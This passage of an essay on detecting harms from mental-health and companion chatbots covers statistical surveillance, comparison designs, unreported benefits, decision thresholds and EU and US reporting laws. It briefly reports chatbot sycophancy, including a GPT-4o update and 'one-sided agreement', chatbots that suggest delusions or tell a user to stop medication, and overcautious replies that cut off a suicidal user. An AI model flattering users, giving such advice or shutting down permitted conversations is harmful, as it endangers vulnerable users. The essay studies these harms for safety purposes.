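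Because of that last condition, the objection also applies to companies that treat silence as evidence of safety. If a company should expect 28 deaths among its users in a year and knows of none, it has learned that its monitoring doesn't find deaths, but almost nothing about whether the chatbot causes them.

#### Comparison groups

The best way to separate cause from coincidence is to compare people who differ only in which product they used. Companies already release new versions to some users first. If they choose those users at random, the groups using the old and new versions should have the same number of coincidental crises.

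Even a comparison of very large groups may not show whether the risk of a rare event has changed. Suppose half of the 10 million users get the new version for four weeks. Each group should have about 54 suicides, and the two counts could easily differ by 20 by chance. A version that raised the risk by a fifth would add only 11 deaths, so the company would usually miss the increase. The company would do better to compare more common outcomes, such as hospital admissions, missed medication or replies that clinicians judge dangerous.

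The company can test any comparison by applying it to an outcome that the product can't affect. *Neurological complications after first dose of COVID-19 vaccines and SARS-CoV-2 infection* found no increase in coeliac disease after vaccination, as expected. It did find an increase in anaphylaxis, which vaccines are known to cause, but only in the first week. For a chatbot, the company could use appendicitis as the unaffected outcome. If admissions for appendicitis also seem to rise among users of the new version, something is wrong with the comparison.

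#### Timing and product changes

Researchers can also compare the same person at different times, which removes differences between people. But the illness itself may cause heavy use just before a crisis, as it may have for some of the Danish patients. Schuemie and colleagues had the reverse problem because people tend to get vaccinated when they are well, so the researchers excluded the 30 days before each vaccination.

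Conversation logs can help establish the order of events. If a user first mentions a plot against her after the chatbot has suggested one, the chatbot may have started the delusion, but if she arrives with the belief fully formed, the chatbot can at most have made things worse. If the chatbot tells her to stop her medication and she writes the next day that she has done so, that exchange is stronger evidence of a link in her case than any statistic could be.

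Another test is whether admissions change when an update is released and withdrawn. If they rise after the release, fall after the withdrawal, and stay level among people who use other chatbots, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. The comparison with other chatbots helps rule out the effect of news coverage, since a story about AI delusions would probably lead doctors to record more cases involving all chatbots. The test works best for harms that appear quickly. The sycophantic GPT-4o update was live for less than a week, which is probably too short to learn much from admissions about a harm that develops slowly.

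An alarm from routine surveillance should therefore lead to a more careful study, but only six of the 18 vaccine studies that Gandhi and colleagues reviewed included one. The company still has to decide what to do with the product while that study is under way.

### Benefits that nobody reports

Users a chatbot has helped are also unlikely to write to the company. If it helps a woman get through a bad night and she goes to work the next morning, the safety log won't show it. A team that counts only harms may therefore close a service that prevents more crises than it causes.

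In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Several had given up therapy because they couldn't afford it, and others had lost their therapist when they moved. Participants valued being able to talk at any hour without being judged or burdening friends. One said, "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through, but I don't." They also described dependence and one-sided agreement, and many kept using the chatbot despite knowing about these problems.

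All 18 participants were active users when the study began, so we can't use it to estimate how often chatbots help or harm people. It does suggest that chatbot use should be compared with what each user would have done otherwise, which for many may be nothing. Vecchione and colleagues cite a reported average wait of 48 days for mental health services in the United States in 2025.

The table shows why this matters, using invented figures for the support chatbot's 20,000 users:

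| What users would otherwise have done | Users | Crises without the chatbot | Crises with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14,000 | 700 | 560 |
| Talked to a friend or relative | 4,000 | 160 | 160 |
| Seen a professional | 2,000 | 40 | 80 |
| **Total** | **20,000** | **900** | **800** |

The chatbot prevents 100 crises overall, so closing it would do harm. But it doubles the number of crises among people who would otherwise have seen a professional. The company should keep the service and try much harder to send those users back to their doctors, because the overall benefit doesn't excuse harm the company could prevent without losing that benefit.

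A company can sometimes measure the difference its chatbot makes, even though it can't observe what its users would have done without it. A clinic with a long waiting list could offer the chatbot to a random half of the people waiting, with safeguards for both groups, and compare how often crises occur in each. That would show the effect on people waiting for care, but not on people who would otherwise have had a friend to call.

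### What a false alarm costs

Restricting a chatbot can hurt people too. If it answers every mention of suicide with a phone number and ends the conversation, a user who finally told someone may conclude that telling people is pointless. Good measurements of this harm are hard to find. In vaccination, Wang, Wang and colleagues warn that mistaking coincidental events for harm caused by a vaccine lowers uptake and leaves people exposed to the disease.

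A company can weigh the two kinds of error with a simple rule. Let p be the probability that the signal is real, B the number of people whom an action would protect if it is, and C the number whom the action would harm if it isn't. The company should act if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as

**p > C ÷ (B + C)**

Suppose going back to the previous version would protect 45 people if the signal is real and harm five if it is false. The company should go back once the signal is more than 10% likely to be real. If closing the service would protect 60 people if the signal is real but leave 90 worse off if it is false, the company should close it only when the signal is more than 60% likely to be real. These thresholds count all harms equally, so a company should adjust them to give a death more weight than a night of distress.

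The numbers will be rough, but they usually support starting with measures that take little effort and are easy to reverse. A clinician's review places almost no burden on users, so a weak signal can be enough to justify one. A sequential test also doesn't have to limit the chance of a false alarm to 5%. If the alarm leads only to a review, a company might sensibly accept 20% to notice harm sooner.

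### What the law requires

Most of these decisions are voluntary. Some laws require companies to monitor their products or report incidents, but few would reveal a harm that nobody had complained about.

#### The EU AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. Mengesha and colleagues note that an accompanying code of practice adds monitoring duties, but that the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. A provider whose own monitoring uncovered an unreported death could have to report it, but probably would not have to report that a user had slowly withdrawn from her friends.

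Article 72, the European Union's *Post-market monitoring by providers* (2024), comes closest to a duty to look for problems. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. Neither article specifies how to analyse the data, although the Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

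The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force in July, amended the Act. According to the amended text in the European Union's *AI Act Documents*, the rules that classify systems as high-risk now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems* treats both as having applied to some regulated products since 2 August 2026. But it is hard to see how a regulator could fully enforce these articles before the classification rules apply.

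An ordinary companion chatbot is unlikely to count as high-risk. If one did, and the same company had made both the chatbot and its underlying model, the company would generally have to report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

#### American laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, address catastrophes and apply to a handful of leading developers. Neither would normally cover one user's psychosis or suicide, whether or not anyone complained.

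JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, counts around 100 state chatbot bills introduced in 2026, 16 of which had become law by the end of July. Many follow California's SB 243, passed in 2025, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to remind known minors that they are not talking to a person. A New York law from the same year requires operators to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address users' suicidal thoughts.

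These laws may help a user who has not complained to anyone, because the chatbot has to respond to what she writes. But responding to her distress does not establish whether the chatbot caused it. According to JCOTS, most of the state proposals also include some reporting by operators, such as annual figures on safety and adverse incidents, but operators can report only the incidents they know about.

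One of two Virginia bills, neither of which passed, would have given operators 15 days to tell the attorney general about any known death, suicide attempt or psychiatric emergency linked to their chatbot, with penalties of up to $50,000 per violation. Because the duty covered only known incidents, a company could have avoided it by not searching its logs or reading its messages.

#### Medical devices

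Rules for medical devices go further. In the United States and the EU, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have contributed to, and EU rules also require them to actively gather safety data. But these rules usually don't cover general-purpose or companion chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues report that, as of May 2026, the FDA had not approved any chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental health disorder.

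Regulation doesn't guarantee that a device will be monitored after release either. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a study in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for such monitoring.

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Would it capture a harm nobody complained about? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Applies to the most powerful models | Possibly, if the provider finds it and it counts as serious |
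| AI Act, Article 72 | Practical effect limited until the high-risk rules apply | Yes in principle, but most chatbots fall outside it |
| AI Act, Article 73 | As for Article 72 | Only if the provider learns of it |
| California's SB 53 | Applies | No, unless it is part of a catastrophe |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in 2027 | No, unless it is part of a catastrophe |
| California's SB 243 | Applies | It may prompt help during a conversation, but is unlikely to reveal the harm |
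| 2026 state chatbot laws | 16 passed by the end of July; terms vary | Only if the operator already knows of it |
| Medical-device rules | Apply to products with a medical purpose | Sometimes, through required monitoring |

### A duty to report does not ensure reports

American hospitals have had reporting duties for much longer than chatbot companies, and they often fail to meet them. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* examined 94 harms that hospitals had captured among the patients it studied from October 2018. Federal or state rules required the hospitals to report 15 of these to an outside authority, but they reported only five.

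Fifteen events are too few to give a precise national rate, but the hospitals already had these harms on record, so they knew about the ten they didn't report. Hospitals voluntarily reported seven of the remaining 79. In total, 12 of the 266 harms that hospitals had answered questions about reached an outside authority.

A regulator that relies on companies' reports has the same problem as a company that relies on complaints. The regulator could ask each company how many conversations it searched, for which harms, and how many known cases its search missed. It could then treat a report of no incidents as incomplete if those figures were missing. It could also have independent clinicians check a sample, much as the hospital inspectors did.

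JCOTS proposes that Virginia's mental health department collect data from local public mental health services on crises associated with digital harms. This additional source wouldn't depend on the companies. If staff asked every patient in crisis about chatbots, the state could learn of cases that neither the user nor the company had reported.
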